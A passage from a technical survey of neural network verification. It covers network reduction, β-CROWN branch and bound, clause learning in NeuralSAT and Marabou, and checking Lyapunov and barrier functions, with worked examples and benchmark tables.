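A separate program can also build the simplified network, so that any verifier can use it. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) uses CROWN to find the stable neurons, then deletes the inactive ones. It merges the active ones instead, because deleting them would create connections that skip a layer.

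Suppose k active neurons feed a layer of n neurons. Each active neuron passes on its input unchanged, so together they contribute one affine function to each neuron in the next layer. The method replaces the k neurons with n new ones that compute these functions. It adds a constant to each new neuron's input to keep it nonnegative, and the next layer subtracts the constant. The method works backwards from the output layer, which usually has few neurons, so n stays small. On the smaller box in the running example, the two active neurons merge into one with input 2x₁.

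Zhong and colleagues tested the reduction on 12 image classifiers, with about 30 queries for each, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 300 seconds per query. They left out properties already known to be false. The table shows five of the networks, with times averaged over the queries that α,β-CROWN solved on both versions.

| Network | Trained to resist attacks | ReLU neurons before | ReLU neurons after | Seconds before | Seconds after |
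|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | no | 1,536 | 992 | 100.5 | 89.8 |
| Convolutional (WideKW), photographs | no | 6,244 | 567 | 13.5 | 11.8 |
| Residual (Resnet4b), photographs | no | 14,436 | 7,607 | 39.3 | 30.8 |
| Convolutional (ConvBig), digits | yes | 48,064 | 3,251 | 43.3 | 26.2 |
| Large residual, photographs in 100 classes | yes | 286,820 | 7,207 | 14.3 | 5.7 |

Across all 12 networks, the reduction made α,β-CROWN 1.52 times as fast on average and raised the number of properties it verified from 335 to 346 out of 359. The gain is modest given that the networks shrank by a factor of 10.6 on average. α,β-CROWN already avoids splitting stable neurons, so the reduction probably saves arithmetic within each subproblem but removes few splits.

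The reduction also made VeriNet, a second complete verifier, 1.65 times as fast and raised the number of properties it verified from 81 to 102. However, 18 of the 21 additional proofs were for two networks that VeriNet couldn't handle in their original form. The reduction converts convolutional and residual networks into plain fully connected ones, which more tools support.

### What current verifiers do

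Current verifiers have this step built in. Before its search, Marabou repeatedly propagates bounds through all the query's constraints and, when the bounds fix a ReLU's phase, replaces that ReLU with a linear constraint. It also merges variables that must be equal and removes those that can take only one value. This preprocessing was sometimes a bottleneck in the first version of Marabou, and Wu and colleagues report that a better data structure made the preprocessing about 60 times faster.

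Marabou then runs DeepPoly and repeats it with updated bounds each time the search reaches a new state. Shmuel and Katz confirm that DeepPoly is still the default in 2026. Wu and colleagues list six alternatives, from simple intervals to mixed-integer programs, and four of the six need an external solver.

α,β-CROWN also relies on bounds throughout its branch-and-bound search, but it computes them on GPUs, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) notes.

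### When few neurons are stable

Settling phases in advance helps less as the input region grows. In the running network, if the box extends r in each direction from (0.6, 0), the inputs to both hidden neurons range from 0.6 − 2r to 0.6 + 2r. Both neurons are stable up to r = 0.3 and unstable beyond it, so a slight increase in r can raise the number of cases from one to four.

Yang and colleagues measured this loss on digit classifiers. Their test allowed each pixel with brightness of at least 1 − δ to brighten, up to the maximum of 1. A larger δ therefore allows more pixels to change, and by larger amounts. The table shows the share of hidden neurons that symbolic propagation proved stable around one image.

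| Hidden layers × neurons per layer | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 98% | 85% | 61% |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 85% | 39% |
| 9 × 200 | 99% | 41% | 15% |

The first two networks differ only in depth, which made no difference until the region became wide. Each unstable neuron loosens the bounds passed to the next layer, making more neurons there unstable. On the largest network, the number of unstable neurons rose from 27 at δ = 0.1 to 1,537 at δ = 0.6, far too many for an exact search to try every combination. The bound method also matters. With plain intervals, only 26% of that network's neurons were provably stable even at δ = 0.1.

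Ehlers saw a similar limit with Planet on a digit classifier with 1,341 nodes. Planet took 107 seconds to prove that the network would not mistake a particular 3 for a 4 when each pixel away from the border could change by 8% of the brightness range. At 12%, it timed out after four hours.

Training also affects how many neurons are stable. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, reduction left between 3% and 10% of the neurons in the five networks trained to resist attacks, and between 9% and 65% in the seven trained without such a defence. The comparison isn't controlled, because the defended networks were also larger and the queries differed. A large reduction doesn't always require this kind of training, since only 9% of the neurons remained in WideKW, one of the undefended networks.

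### Time spent on bounds against splits saved

Tighter bounds are worth computing only if they take less time than the splits they remove. Each additional stable neuron halves the worst-case number of phase combinations, but the search might never have reached most of them anyway.

Zhong and colleagues compared CROWN with α-CROWN for finding stable neurons. On the fully connected digit network, CROWN left 992 neurons after 0.14 seconds, and α-CROWN left 901 after 3.1 seconds. On the other networks where both methods ran, α-CROWN took 6 to 18 times as long and left at most about 3% fewer neurons. They therefore used CROWN for the rest of their experiments.

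Planet's linear programs give much tighter bounds than symbolic propagation but take longer to solve. For the 6 × 100 network at δ = 0.6, they proved 493 of the 600 neurons stable, compared with 236 for symbolic propagation. A robustness test of the same network on another image took 1,297 seconds with Planet's bounds and 90 seconds with symbolic propagation. Ehlers had to simplify the digit classifier because a single bounding program for the original network took more than 30 minutes.

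Shmuel and Katz tested multi-neuron inequalities by comparing three versions of Marabou that differ only in the bounds computed before the search, so their results isolate this trade-off. The table gives the number of queries solved for each network. LeakyReLU is a variant of ReLU that multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

| Network | Queries | DeepPoly only | Extra inequalities for a few neurons | Extra inequalities for nearly all neurons |
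|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |

On the 5 × 100 network, DeepPoly was already sufficient for nearly every query, leaving little to gain. On the 8 × 100 network, adding a few inequalities nearly tripled the number of solved queries. The most computationally intensive bounds were the best choice only on the network with products and softmax, where they solved all 36 queries. Those queries took an average of 6,485 seconds each, so a one-hour limit would have removed much of that advantage.

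## Linear bounds and learned conflicts inside the search

If the first bounds don't settle a query, branch and bound computes new ones after every split. Each split makes one more neuron linear, which can tighten the bounds enough to settle the subproblem.

### The search tree of the running network

A verifier that uses linear bounds in branch and bound repeats these steps:

1. Compute an upper bound on the output for the current subproblem.
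2. If the bound meets the property, discard the subproblem.
3. Otherwise, run the network at the point where the linear bound is highest. If the output violates the property, return that point as a counterexample.
4. If it doesn't, split an unstable neuron and add both cases to the list of open subproblems.

The property holds once the list is empty. For the running network and N ≤ 2.5, the search visits five nodes:

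| Node | Phases fixed so far | Linear upper bound on N | Largest value on the box | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x₁ + 2 | 3 | split the first neuron |
| 2 | first inactive | (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | 2 | settled |
| 3 | first active | (3x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 | 3 | split the second neuron |
| 4 | first active, second inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 | settled |
| 5 | both active | 2x₁ | 2 | settled |

At node 2, the first neuron contributes 0 and the second keeps its upper line, so the bound drops to 2 and the search doesn't need to split the second neuron there. At node 3, the first neuron contributes exactly x₁ + x₂, but the bound stays at 3. The bound reaches 3 at the corner (1, 1), where the network's actual output is 2, so that corner isn't a counterexample.

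The tree has three leaves, one fewer than full enumeration, and the search solves no linear programs. The saving is small because the network has only two neurons. In a larger network, settling a subproblem that still has k unstable neurons avoids checking up to 2ᵏ combinations.

### The inequality that CROWN ignores

A split replaces a ReLU with a linear function and restricts the inputs to one side of a boundary. At node 2, for example, the inputs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Plain CROWN uses the linear function but still maximises over the whole box, because its closed formula only works for simple regions such as boxes and balls.

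Ignoring the inequality does not loosen the bound in the running example. The bound at node 3 is highest at (1, 1), which satisfies x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, so a linear program that included the inequality would also give 3. In other problems, the highest point violates the inequality. Suppose the bound to maximise on the same box is x₁ + 0.5x₂, and a split has added x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Plain CROWN returns 1.5, from the corner (1, 1), which violates the inequality. With the inequality included, the maximum is 0.5, at (1, −1).

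β-CROWN includes the inequality without a linear programming solver. It picks a multiplier β ≥ 0 and maximises

x₁ + 0.5x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)x₁ + (0.5 − β)x₂.

At every point allowed by the split, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so the extra term is never negative. The new expression is therefore at least as large as the old one at those points, and its maximum over the full box is still a valid upper bound. That maximum is |1 − β| + |0.5 − β|:

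| β | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 |

With β = 0, the method is plain CROWN. Any β from 0.5 to 1 gives the exact maximum. A larger β makes the bound looser again, but still valid.

In a deep network, β-CROWN adds these terms during the backward pass. At each ReLU layer, it replaces the neurons' outputs with their lines as usual. For an upper bound, it then adds βz for each neuron split to active and −βz for each neuron split to inactive, where z is the neuron's input and β is that neuron's own multiplier. It carries these terms back through the remaining layers to the network's inputs. Wang and colleagues show that, with fixed multipliers, the cost grows with network size at the same rate as for CROWN.

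The verifier tunes the multipliers β together with the slopes α by gradient steps, and resets any negative β to 0. In the experiments, it took 20 steps per bound. Stopping early is safe because every non-negative β gives a sound bound. With the best α and β, the bound equals that of a linear program with the same relaxations, split inequalities and intermediate bounds.

β-CROWN can re-optimize the hidden neurons' bounds after each split. As with α-CROWN, optimizing these bounds can sometimes give a tighter result than the linear program. Wang and colleagues found this too slow for the networks they tested, so they computed the hidden neurons' bounds once, before the first split, and afterwards updated only those of the neurons being split. This makes each bound looser but lets the verifier examine many more subproblems in the same time.

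### When completeness needs a linear program

Branch and bound with plain CROWN isn't complete, even after it has split every unstable neuron. Suppose the exact output is x₁ + 0.5x₂ in a region where all phases are fixed, and the property requires an output of at most 1. The maximum output in that region is 0.5, so the property holds, but plain CROWN still gives an upper bound of 1.5 and has no neuron left to split. The earlier verifier by Xu and colleagues used CROWN in this way, so it needed a linear programming solver for such cases.

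Some combinations of phases contain no inputs. For example, two neurons might have pre-activations x₁ + x₂ − 1.2 and x₁ − x₂ − 1.2 on the usual box. Either neuron can be active, but they can't both be active, because adding the two conditions gives 2x₁ ≥ 2.4 and x₁ is at most 1. Plain CROWN doesn't check the two conditions together, so it may keep splitting an empty region.

The verifier can detect the contradiction through the multipliers. Setting both to β adds β(2x₁ − 2.4) to the upper bound. This term is at most −0.4β on the box, so the bound falls without limit as β grows. Once the bound drops below the property's threshold, the verifier discards the region. The multipliers play the same role as in a Farkas certificate.

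Wang and colleagues prove that β-CROWN with branch and bound is complete without a linear programming solver. Once every unstable neuron is split, only the multipliers remain to be tuned, and every local optimum of this problem is a global one. The proof requires the tuning to converge, which a line search (a method that chooses the length of each step) can ensure. A fixed limit of 20 steps may end the tuning too soon and leave an empty region open, which slows verification but can't produce a wrong proof. In most real runs, the verifier finishes or times out long before it has split every unstable neuron.

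### Thousands of subproblems at once

A GPU can run the backward pass for many subproblems together. In each round, the β-CROWN verifier takes up to n open subproblems, chooses a neuron to split in each, and bounds the resulting 2n subproblems in one batch. The GPU's memory limits the batch size. On an RTX 3090 with 24 GB, Wang and colleagues used n = 1,024 for three small photograph classifiers but only 8 for a residual network.

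They tested the three small classifiers on 100 properties each, with a one-hour limit per property. The table compares four verifiers. BaBSR is a splitting rule that quickly estimates how much each split would improve the bound. FSB takes the top few candidates from such a rule, computes actual bounds for them and picks the best. Each cell gives the average time in seconds, followed by the share of properties that timed out.

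| Verifier | Base network | Wide network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 (36%) | 2,871 (49%) | 2,751 (39%) |
| CROWN without split inequalities | 695 (17%) | 496 (9%) | 106 (1%) |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR | 226 (6%) | 118 (3%) | 6.1 (0%) |
| β-CROWN, FSB | 118 (3%) | 78 (2%) | 5.7 (0%) |

With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN was about 10 times faster than linear programs on the base network and about 450 times faster on the deep one. The timeouts make the gap look smaller than it is, since a run stopped after an hour might have needed much longer. But the times for the first two verifiers come from their developers, so hardware differences may explain some of the speedup.

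Most of the gain over linear programs comes from processing more subproblems. On the base network, β-CROWN with BaBSR explored about 2,250 branches per second, while the linear programming verifier explored about one every two seconds. A tighter bound doesn't necessarily make up for a slower search. A GPU verifier with the same splitting rule but a tighter relaxation than the usual triangles needed about 12,000 branches on average, compared with 510,000 for β-CROWN, but it took longer, at 382 seconds, and timed out slightly more often.

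The split inequalities also reduce the number of branches. On the deep network, where few runs timed out, the verifier without them explored 2,455 branches on average, while β-CROWN with BaBSR explored 205. The two verifiers differ in other ways too, so the inequalities may not account for the whole reduction.

Stopping the search early still gives a valid bound, as it does in the search for Lipschitz constants. Wang and colleagues used this to count how many of 1,000 test images each method could verify. The table below includes PRIMA, which uses relaxations that involve several neurons at once. The last column gives the limit set by attacks, which no sound verifier can exceed.

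| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | β-CROWN, FSB | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 × 100, digits | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| Small convolutional, digits | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Large convolutional, photographs | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Residual, photographs | 24.1% | 24.8% | 24.8% | 24.8% |

Splitting helped most where CROWN's first bounds were loose. On the residual network, CROWN alone was already close to the limit, so the search could improve the result only slightly. β-CROWN took between 1.6 and 102 seconds per image on these networks. For the fully connected network, β-CROWN relied on a mixed-integer solver to tighten the hidden neurons' bounds before the search, a step that isn't practical for larger networks.

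Splitting with bounds that are quick to compute can also verify more images in less time than a much tighter relaxation without splitting. On a digit classifier trained to resist attacks, the semidefinite method SDP-FO verified 43.4% of images and took more than 20 hours per image. β-CROWN, which uses splitting, verified 70.5% and took an average of 21 seconds per image.

### What a conflict clause adds

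Plain branch and bound doesn't record conflict clauses when it discards subproblems. Solvers that record them also use two other techniques from SAT solving.

Unit propagation uses clauses to fix phases without a split. If a clause requires at least one of several phases and the search has ruled out all but one, the remaining phase must hold. Fixing it may leave another clause with one option, so the process repeats until nothing changes. A restart abandons the current splits and begins again from the root in a different order, but keeps the learned clauses.

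A clause that mentions fewer phases excludes more phase combinations. At node 4 of the running tree, the first neuron is active and the second is inactive. The simplest clause mentions both phases and excludes only this combination, one of the network's four. But the first neuron's phase is irrelevant, because fixing only the second neuron as inactive gives a CROWN bound of (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. The shorter clause, "the second neuron is active", therefore holds for every counterexample and excludes two of the four combinations.

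The shorter clause saves no work in this small tree, because the second neuron is active at the only remaining leaf. If the same two neurons were part of a larger network and the same argument held, the clause would fix the second neuron's phase throughout the search, including in every branch where the first neuron is inactive.

A clause that lists every split on the way to a leaf rules out nothing new in the rest of the same tree, because every other branch already differs from that leaf in the phase of at least one split. The clause becomes useful only if the search restarts with a different order of splits, or if the solver combines it with other clauses to derive a shorter one.

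Solvers derive shorter clauses by tracing a contradiction back to its causes. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with five neurons and four known clauses, which are equivalent to these rules:

- If neuron 1 is active, neuron 2 is active.
- If neuron 1 is active and neuron 5 is inactive, neuron 3 is active.
- If neuron 2 is active, neuron 4 is active.
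- Neurons 3 and 4 are never both active.

The solver made neuron 5 inactive at its third split, and now makes neuron 1 active at its sixth. Unit propagation then makes neurons 2, 4 and 3 active in turn, which breaks the last rule. Neuron 1 made neuron 2 active, neuron 2 made neuron 4 active, and neurons 1 and 5 together made neuron 3 active. The contradiction therefore depends only on neurons 1 and 5, so the solver learns a new clause requiring neuron 1 to be inactive or neuron 5 to be active. The fourth and fifth splits didn't contribute to the contradiction, so the solver undoes them along with the sixth and returns to the third. Neuron 5 is still inactive there, so the new clause immediately makes neuron 1 inactive. The solver does all this without computing a bound on the network.

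A clause can also tighten the bounds. If d₁ and d₂ are the 0/1 phases of the two neurons in the running network, the longer clause from node 4 is the linear inequality d₁ ≤ d₂. A relaxation can include this inequality even when it lets d₁ and d₂ take values between 0 and 1. An inequality added this way is called a cutting plane. GCP-CROWN extends β-CROWN's multipliers to general cutting planes, and BICCOS derives cutting planes from branches that the search has already refuted.

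### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT, the verifier of Duong and colleagues, joins clause learning to the linear bounds of auto_LiRPA. It gives each neuron a true/false variable for its phase. After every split and round of unit propagation, it does the following:

1. Solve a linear program to check that some input satisfies the inequalities from the phases fixed so far.
2. Use linear programs to shrink the range of each network input under those inequalities.
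3. Compute linear bounds on the smaller box. If they rule out a counterexample, analyse the conflict and learn a clause.
4. Otherwise, fix the phase of every neuron that the new bounds show to be stable.

Shrinking the input box is another way to use the inequality that plain CROWN ignores. The paper's own example has inputs x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and the output

y = −ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 1.

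The property to prove is y ≤ 0, but the first bound is only y ≤ 1. NeuralSAT assumes the second neuron is inactive, which lowers the bound to −1, so it learns that the second neuron must be active in any counterexample. This means x₁ + x₂ > 1, and since x₁ is at most 1, x₂ must be positive. The first neuron's input is then at least 0.5, so that neuron must be active too. With both phases fixed, y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5, so NeuralSAT has proved the property after choosing a phase for only one neuron.

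Fixing phases from the bounds in step 4 added about 4% to the running time on average. NeuralSAT chooses splits with the same FSB rule as β-CROWN. It restarts after exploring 300 branches or after 50 seconds, and the experiments allowed at most three restarts.

Duong and colleagues tested the restarts on 60 hard properties of photograph classifiers, with a limit of 30 minutes each. They had excluded problems that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, MN-BaB, could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the properties with restarts, 20 more than without them, and the median number of splits fell by 9%. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding restarts to clause learning, not the benefit of clause learning itself.

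α,β-CROWN proved all 60 properties without learning any clauses, and MN-BaB proved 47. On all the larger networks in the study, α,β-CROWN solved 322 problems and NeuralSAT solved 306. The gap may partly reflect tuning, because α,β-CROWN's developers had adjusted about ten parameters for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. Even so, these results don't show that a verifier with fast bounds needs clause learning.

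Duong and colleagues also argue that clauses become more powerful as networks grow, but the fraction of phase combinations a clause excludes depends on its length, not on the size of the network. On their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the learned clauses mentioned 16 phases on average, so each could exclude up to 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. That is one in 65,536 of all combinations, and most of those may never occur for any input.

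### Clauses from proofs

Isac and colleagues shorten clauses with the Farkas certificates that Marabou already produces for infeasible subproblems. They keep a phase in the clause only if the certificate uses a bound or equation from that phase.

At node 4 of the tree in the running example, the result depends on which certificate the solver finds. A counterexample must satisfy f₁ + f₂ ≥ 2.5, where f₁ and f₂ are the neurons' outputs.

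- One certificate uses f₁ = x₁ + x₂, which requires the first neuron to be active, together with f₂ = 0 and the limits of the box. The clause then contains both phases.
- Another uses f₁ ≤ 2, which holds on the whole box in either phase, together with f₂ = 0. The clause then contains only the second phase.

The bound f₁ ≤ 2 is one of Marabou's lemmas. The method traces each lemma's certificate in the same way and adds any phases the lemma depends on. It examines only the certificate it already has, so it doesn't search for the shortest possible clause.

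According to Isac and colleagues, earlier verifiers with clause learning, such as Planet, NeuralSAT and DeepCDCL (2024), either use a naive method to obtain clauses or solve more linear programs to shorten them. To test whether better explanations matter, Isac and colleagues compared several versions of Marabou on 2,340 queries about robot navigation. The three versions with clause learning also used restarts and a splitting rule that prioritizes neurons from recent clauses.

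| Version of Marabou | Average for SAT queries, seconds | Average for UNSAT queries, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No clauses | 0.054 | 8.29 |
| Clauses that list all current phases | 0.094 | 3.18 |
| Clauses from Gurobi's minimal conflicts | 0.091 | 3.09 |
| Clauses from Marabou's certificates | 0.066 | 2.34 |

Certificates reduced the time for UNSAT queries by 26% compared with clauses that listed all phases. Gurobi's conflicts contain no unnecessary constraints, yet they gave almost no improvement over the full list, probably because computing them took extra time. SAT queries were slightly slower in every version with clauses, but they were so quick that the difference hardly matters.

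A second experiment on 180 ACAS Xu queries separated the techniques. The times below are averages over the queries that every version solved.

| Version of Marabou | Average time, seconds |
|---|---|
| No clauses | 6,551 |
| Clauses from certificates | 2,550 |
| The same, with the new splitting rule | 2,524 |
| The same clauses, with restarts | 2,308 |
| The same clauses, with further shortening | 2,769 |
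| Clauses, new splitting rule and restarts | 2,204 |

Clauses alone made Marabou about 2.6 times as fast, and adding the splitting rule and restarts raised this to 3.0. The versions with clauses solved all 180 queries within the 30-hour limit, while the version without them solved 175. Spending more time finding shorter clauses made the solver slower, so a moderately short clause that is quick to compute can be better.

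In both experiments, Isac and colleagues used as their baseline a version of Marabou with symbolic bounds and parallel search turned off, because neither works with proof production yet. They compared their solver with the full version of Marabou on queries about activation patterns, which are sets of phases typical of one class. One such query is whether some input matches a pattern for class 0, matches none of the given patterns for classes 1 and 2, and still receives a label other than 0. The SAT solver can take these conditions directly as clauses.

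On queries with a single pattern, the solver with clauses did worse than both the full Marabou and NeuralSAT, but it did much better on queries that combined several patterns. NeuralSAT was also fast on many of these combined queries, but only because it tried attacks before its search. With the attacks turned off, it ran out of time or memory on every combined query. When the researchers narrowed the input ranges so that all the queries became UNSAT, the full Marabou was fastest. They suggest that its symbolic bounds were especially effective on the smaller regions.

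### Clauses and GPUs

Clause learning is harder to combine with a batched GPU search. Unit propagation and conflict analysis follow chains of implications one step at a time, which suits a CPU, while the GPU may be bounding a thousand subproblems at once. If the GPU has to wait for the clauses, the delay can be longer than the time saved by discarding branches. Long clauses add to the delay because the solver has to store and check them even though they rarely apply.

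The speed-ups from certificates don't settle this question, because Isac and colleagues ran every query on a single CPU. Marabou spends much longer on each subproblem than β-CROWN does, so it gains more from each branch it avoids. A verifier that processes thousands of branches per second may need much stronger clauses to benefit as much.

### Reusing conflicts across queries

Many tasks involve a series of related queries about one network, and a conflict learned in one query can help with the next. Elsaleh and colleagues prove that reusing the conflict is safe if the new query is at least as strict, meaning that its input region and its set of undesired outputs both lie within the old ones. A combination of phases that had no counterexample under the looser conditions can't have one under the stricter ones.

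The clause "the second neuron is active" was learned for N ≤ 2.5 on the full box of the running network. It also holds for N ≤ 2.7, which excludes fewer outputs, and for any smaller box. It may fail on a larger box. If x₁ and x₂ range from −2 to 2, N is 4 at (2, 2), where the second neuron's input is 0, and N still exceeds 2.5 at nearby points where that neuron is inactive.

In Elsaleh and colleagues' version of Marabou, a SAT solver stores the conflicts from earlier queries. After computing bounds at each node, Marabou passes the fixed phases to the SAT solver, which may show that they contradict a stored conflict or imply another phase. The team tested the method on three tasks.

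| Task | Measure | Without reuse | With reuse | Conflicts stored | Times they pruned a branch or fixed a phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe change to a digit image | average seconds | 315.6 | 233.5 | 107.4 | 8.2 |
| Checking a spacecraft docking controller | average seconds | 84.1 | 43.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
| Explaining traffic sign labels | average number of inputs in the explanation | 848.5 | 844.2 | 92.1 | 2.3 |

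The first task uses binary search to find how much an image can change before its label changes. A query about a small change can reuse conflicts from queries about larger ones, but not the other way round. Reuse made the search 1.35 times as fast and raised the number of images completed within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

The second task had the largest gain, a factor of 1.92. If Marabou can't settle a query in five seconds, it halves the input region and gives each half a longer limit. Both halves are stricter than the original query, so Marabou can reuse everything it learned before the timeout. The comparison covers only the 491 of the 680 queries that needed at least one such split. Without reuse, two of these 491 reached the overall limit of 20 minutes, but they account for only about 5 of the 40 seconds saved on average.

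The third task is to find a small set of pixels that guarantees the label. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced conflicts that later queries could reuse, and the final explanations were hardly any smaller with reuse. Reuse mainly helped the search find small explanations sooner. For about the first 20 seconds, it gave no advantage and sometimes made the search slightly slower, because Marabou was still recording conflicts.

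The stored conflicts took effect only about 2 to 8 times per task on average. One likely reason is that this version of Marabou records every split on the way to a failed branch, including irrelevant ones, so a later query can use the conflict only if it reaches nearly the same combination of phases. Clauses from certificates would often be shorter, and they would also be safe to reuse, because the proof of safe reuse covers any conflict that follows from the earlier query.

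## Properties about a network's derivative

The methods described so far use derivative bounds to help prove properties of a network's output, but some properties concern the derivative itself. Most of these come from control theory, where a network serves as evidence that a physical system will stabilize or stay safe. The proof depends on how the network's output changes as the system moves.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

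The state x of a system lists quantities such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The dynamics f give the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x). If a controller steers the system, f includes the controller's response. In this section, f means the dynamics, and V or h is the network to verify.

An equilibrium is a state where f is 0, so the system stays there. A Lyapunov function V acts like a measure of energy around it and must meet three conditions:

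1. V is 0 at the equilibrium.
2. V is positive everywhere else in the region.
3. ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere except at the equilibrium.

By the chain rule, ∇V·f is the rate at which V changes as the system moves. The third condition therefore makes V decrease along every path, and a path that stays in the region must approach the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which this happens.

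A barrier function h proves safety instead of stability. The states with h ≥ 0 must include no unsafe ones, and on them h must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x), for some constant α > 0.

Where h is large, it may fall quickly, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to 0 as h approaches 0, so h never becomes negative and the system never leaves the set. For a control barrier function, the controller can choose an input u at each state, and the inequality only has to hold for the best choice, which adds a maximum over u to the condition. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that this maximum is easy to compute if the dynamics are linear in u and the permitted inputs form a polytope, because the best choice is then at a corner.

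The decrease condition involves the Jacobian because time is continuous. In discrete time, the condition compares V at the next state with V at the current one, so a verifier only has to bound outputs.

The running network N can't be a Lyapunov function around the origin, because it equals 0 throughout the left-hand triangle. Adding its mirror image fixes this:

V(x) = N(x) + N(−x) = 2·max(|x₁|, |x₂|).

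V has four ReLU neurons but is linear on each of the same four triangles. Under the simple dynamics ẋ = −x, every state moves straight towards the origin. The gradient in the right-hand triangle is (2, 0), so ∇V·f = −2x₁ = −V there. The same equation, ∇V·f = −V, holds in the other three triangles, so V is a Lyapunov function on the box. The function h = 1 − V is a barrier function for the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most 0.5, since h changes at the rate V, which is never negative.

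### How dReal decides these conditions

Exact case splitting can't handle smooth activation functions. Here it can fail even for ReLU networks, because the dynamics often contain sines or products of state variables. dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear real arithmetic that Gao, Kong and Clarke introduced in 2013, accepts formulas with such terms directly and has often been used to verify Lyapunov and barrier functions.

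To check a Lyapunov function, the user runs dReal to search for a state that violates a condition, such as a state where ∇V·f ≥ 0. dReal uses interval arithmetic to remove boxes of states, or parts of boxes, that can't contain a solution. It then halves the remaining boxes and repeats.

This process might never finish when a solution lies exactly on the boundary of a condition, so the user sets a small tolerance δ. dReal then returns either UNSAT or δ-SAT. UNSAT means the original query has no solution, which proves the property. δ-SAT means only that the query has a solution after dReal loosens its constraints by δ. That solution may be a real counterexample, or it may satisfy only the loosened constraints.

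For V and ẋ = −x, a state satisfies the original query if −2·max(|x₁|, |x₂|) ≥ 0. With δ = 0.01, the loosened query only requires this value to be at least −0.01, so every state within 0.005 of the origin in both coordinates satisfies it. dReal can therefore prove the decrease condition only if the user excludes a small region around the origin. Methods based on linear bounds must also exclude such a region, because ∇V·f is 0 at the equilibrium and no upper bound that covers this point can be strictly negative.

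### Bounding the whole condition

A verifier can also treat ∇V·f as one large function and bound it from above. The tutorial by Li and colleagues describes how α,β-CROWN does this:

1. Write V, the controller and the dynamics as one chain of elementary operations.
2. Extend the chain with the operations that compute ∇V by the chain rule, much as training software does, and then with the product ∇V·f.
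3. Run the usual backward pass, with McCormick relaxations for products, to get an affine bound on ∇V·f over a box of states.
4. If the bound is inconclusive, halve the box and repeat for both parts.

A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method splits the input space rather than ReLU phases, so it also works for smooth networks.

The ReLU function V shows why linear bounds help. Take ẋ = −x again, and the box where x₁ and x₂ both run from 0.25 to 0.75. Here x₁ + x₂ is always positive, while x₁ − x₂ can have either sign. The gradient is therefore (1 + s, 1 − s), with an unknown s between −1 and 1, so each entry lies between 0 and 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each of the products (1 + s)(−x₁) and (1 − s)(−x₂) by 0. Their sum could then be 0, which leaves the condition open. The McCormick relaxation instead gives

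(1 + s)(−x₁) ≤ −0.25(1 + s) and (1 − s)(−x₂) ≤ −0.25(1 − s).

When the backward pass adds these bounds, s cancels and the total is −0.5. This total is the exact maximum of ∇V·f on the box, and it proves the condition there. Over the full box from −1 to 1, intervals give an upper bound of 4, so a verifier that uses them has to split.

Smooth activation functions also need a relaxation for their derivatives. The derivative of the hyperbolic tangent is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1. Earlier software could bound it as 1 − tanh² by combining separate relaxations for the hyperbolic tangent and the square, but the result was too loose. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the curve directly with tangents and lines between endpoints, as CROWN does for the sigmoid.

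### Levels, boxes and splits

α,β-CROWN accepts boxes as input regions, but a Lyapunov proof concerns a level set, such as all states with V ≤ c₂. Demanding that V fall everywhere in the surrounding box would be too strict, because a valid V may rise outside the level set. The method of Li and colleagues therefore checks that every state in the box satisfies at least one of three conditions:

∇V·f < 0, or V < c₁, or V > c₂.

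The verifier discards a part of the box as soon as its bounds prove one of the conditions for the whole part. The lower level c₁ marks the hole around the equilibrium. A second check verifies that f does not point outwards on the part of the box's surface where V ≤ c₂. If both checks succeed, every path that starts in the box with V ≤ c₂ reaches V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. In the two- and four-dimensional example systems that Li and colleagues list, the hole takes up at most 0.08% of the region of attraction.

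Choosing c₁ and c₂ used to require bisection, with a complete verification run for every candidate value. The new algorithm adjusts them during a single run. When it finds a counterexample, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude that state. The parts it has already verified stay verified, because the band between the two levels only shrinks.

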